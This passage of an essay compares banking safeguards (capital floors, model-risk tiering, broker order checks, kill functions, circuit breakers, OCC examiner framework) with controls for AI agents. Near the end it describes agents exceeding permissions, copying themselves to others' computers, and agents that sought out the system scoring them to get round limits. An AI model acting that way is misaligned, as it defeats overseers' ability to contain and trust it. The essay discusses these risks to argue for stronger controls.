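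If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use the floor of $72.5 billion. Refining the models until they give $50 billion would not change that, so the bank would gain nothing from the extra effort. The floor limits the reward for a low risk figure, and so limits the optimisation pressure on the models.

The drawback is that a bank whose assets really are as safe as estimated has to hold more capital than it needs. The bank can also reduce its capital requirement by buying assets whose risk the standard method underestimates, so some of the optimisation pressure moves from one proxy for risk to another. I still think the floor is the better idea to borrow for AI, since it works even when nobody can tell whether the favourable estimate is right. An equivalent would be a minimum set of controls for any agent that can move money, whatever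 the developer concluded in its safety case.

National rules lag behind the standard and differ from each other, which Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes as fragmented implementation. In the EU, the output floor began at 50% in 2025 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, but the EU postponed the new market-risk rules to January 2027. The UK planned to start its version of the package that month, except for the new rules on banks' own market-risk models, which would start in January 2028. In the United States, existing law makes the largest banks meet the higher of the model-based and standard requirements, though the standard calculation still relies on banks' own models for market risk. US agencies asked for comments on new capital proposals on 19 March 2026, according to the *2026 news releases* (2026) of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national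 banks. Banks in all three places that used their own market-risk models therefore still used the older multipliers of 3 to 4 throughout 2026.

### Which models get the closest checks

Banks use models for much more than trading risk, and they don't test most of those models with a daily count of breaches. Model risk management is the general practice for controlling models. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, sorts them by risk, and has people other than a model's builders check whether it works.

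In the United States, the main guidance on model risk for 15 years was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2. A model's materiality now depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. Its inherent risk depends on its complexity, assumptions and data. A bank may do little more than monitor an immaterial model, while a material one warrants rigorous testing, normally before first use.

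The replacement mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that it also defines a model more narrowly than before. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory. The old order-routing function that ruined Knight Capital would probably not have counted as a model under this definition.

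The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, saying that both are new and changing fast. Banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems. The OCC promised in its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

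Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority took a broader view in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). The principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. They cover models with qualitative output, such as a system that recommends products to customers. The regulator also says banks should consider applying parts of the principles to complex rule-based systems, such as electronic trading systems.

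Under SS1/23, a bank assigns each model to a tier based on its materiality and complexity. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management* explains that materiality should reflect qualitative factors as well as measures such as exposure size and book value, and that riskier models need more controls and more frequent validation. The people who validate a model should have no stake in whether the bank approves it. Seven organisations that responded to the draft found the tiering rules too prescriptive. The regulator let banks choose how to measure complexity but still required them to measure it, because more complex models tend to be more uncertain.

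Banking regulators care about a model's sophistication mainly because it gives them reason to expect undetected errors. A complex model used only for trivial decisions would still get little attention.

### Limits on trading programs

An algorithm that sends orders to an exchange can cause damage before a validator reviews it. Trading controls therefore apply to the orders, regardless of what produced them.

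Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The broker's system must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must also keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but the SEC found that it had not linked the account to any automatic block on new orders.

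The EU's equivalent, a 2017 regulation called RTS 6, covers more of an algorithm's life. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before first use and after any substantial update. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also set limits on things such as the number of securities it trades and the value of its orders, much like the limited release of an AI model. Each year the firm must also test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

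While an algorithm is running, a trading firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. OpenAI's corresponding target for its research models is 30 minutes. The trading firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, whatever market they are on. The kill function can't undo a completed trade, so the limits set before trading matter more.

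Circuit breakers apply the same principle to a whole market. US exchanges stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. At 20% they close until the next day. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. They are triggered by the size of the fall, whatever its cause, so they work equally well on panicking people and on algorithms that have all learned the same strategy.

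An announced trigger can change behaviour before anyone reaches it. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that halted stock trading when the market fell by 5% and 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, and the market closed early twice in four trading days. The authorities then suspended the scheme. Its two triggers were unusually close together, so the episode doesn't show that circuit breakers fail in general. It does suggest that an automatic pause for AI development could make developers rush to finish a training run before the pause begins.

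### Credit scores and the people they refuse

Capital and trading limits protect banks and markets but do little for someone wrongly refused a loan. The EU AI Act addresses that harm by classifying AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

A company that supplies such a system will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. The lender will have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and tell applicants that it is in use. Applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely on existing law, including data-protection rules that restrict fully automated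 decisions.

Lenders have the same duties whether they use a small scoring model or a frontier model. Observed error is a poor guide here because a lender eventually finds out which borrowers can't repay, but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. A credit model can have an excellent record on the loans a bank made and still be unfair to the people the bank turned away, which is a good reason to require testing and explanations as well as a count of losses.

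### What supervisors want to know about agents

The OCC filled part of the gap in the American guidance on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term that a presidential order now prescribes. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), its main principle is that controls should scale with the consequences of failure or misuse. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, the agency delegated to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

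The OCC's supervisory framework has four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances, and Tier 4 is for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. The factors that determine a system's tier include whether anyone can reverse its decisions.

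The study aid and the trading agent from the earlier comparison would probably be at opposite ends of this scale, whereas MAIAM put them only one tier apart. The OCC's approach seems better for a bank deciding how closely to supervise a particular product, though it would not show whether the underlying model would be dangerous if others used it.

Mayer Brown reports that a bank may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. An agent that exceeded its permissions and made a profit would still count as a failure of the bank's controls. This approach deserves wider use because it gives supervisors an observed error to act on before there is any loss.

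However, the framework is not binding. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, so two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent. Examiners have much less discretion under the traffic-light test.

In June, US examiners asked whether banks had kill switches and human oversight for AI agents, according to Reuters' sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October the questions had become more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the three main US agencies were asking what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and whether the bank can audit its decisions. The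 Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

The FDIC has also asked how its technology examinations could distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experimentation. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a warning from Senator Ruben Gallego that AI agents monitoring risk could set off a run on banks. A limit on each agent would not prevent such a run, just as a limit on each fund would not prevent funds from all selling at once.

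### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The traffic-light test also works well for small, frequent failures by AI agents. If a developer claims that its agent takes unauthorised actions in at most 1% of tasks, an evaluator could check 250 randomly chosen tasks and use the same zones. The agent would have to behave in those tasks as it does elsewhere, whereas bank supervisors don't have to worry that the market will behave differently during a test.

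Claims about rare disasters are harder to check against a track record. If a developer claims that its systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the true figure is 5%, there is still a 60% chance that nothing will have happened after ten years. A value-at-risk model with the same fivefold error would have only a 0.5% chance of staying in the green zone for a single year, because its predictions are tested every trading day.

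Operational risk covers losses from fraud, failed systems and human error. The largest of these losses are rare, so banks had too few outcomes to validate their estimates. The Basel Committee once let banks use their own models to set capital requirements for operational risk, but its 2017 reforms replaced those models with a standard formula. This is probably a closer precedent than the traffic-light test for catastrophic AI risk, where outcomes are also scarce.

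A capital requirement also works only for losses that money can cover. If a bank's model is 14% too optimistic, 14% more capital makes up for it. An AI developer could hold capital or insurance against a customer's lost data in the same way, but no reserve would make up for a pandemic. A larger reserve would also do little to deter a company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway.

Trading controls rely on the ability to stop trading. An exchange can close for 15 minutes, and a broker can cancel orders that have not yet traded. But if an AI agent has copied itself to somebody else's computers or published a working attack, it may be too late to cancel the action. Testing may also need to be repeated. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a single validation may not be enough for systems that give varying answers or that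 change when a supplier updates the model.

I worry most that an AI agent may try to get round its limits, which a conventional trading algorithm doesn't do. The algorithm may send a million bad orders, but the check will block every one that breaks the rule. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went looking for the system that scored them. Sophistication matters again with agents like that, because it determines whether they can break through the security around a limit. The requirement that brokers keep direct and exclusive control of their checks is therefore worth copying for AI, but someone would have to test the controls with agents at least as capable as the ones they have to contain.
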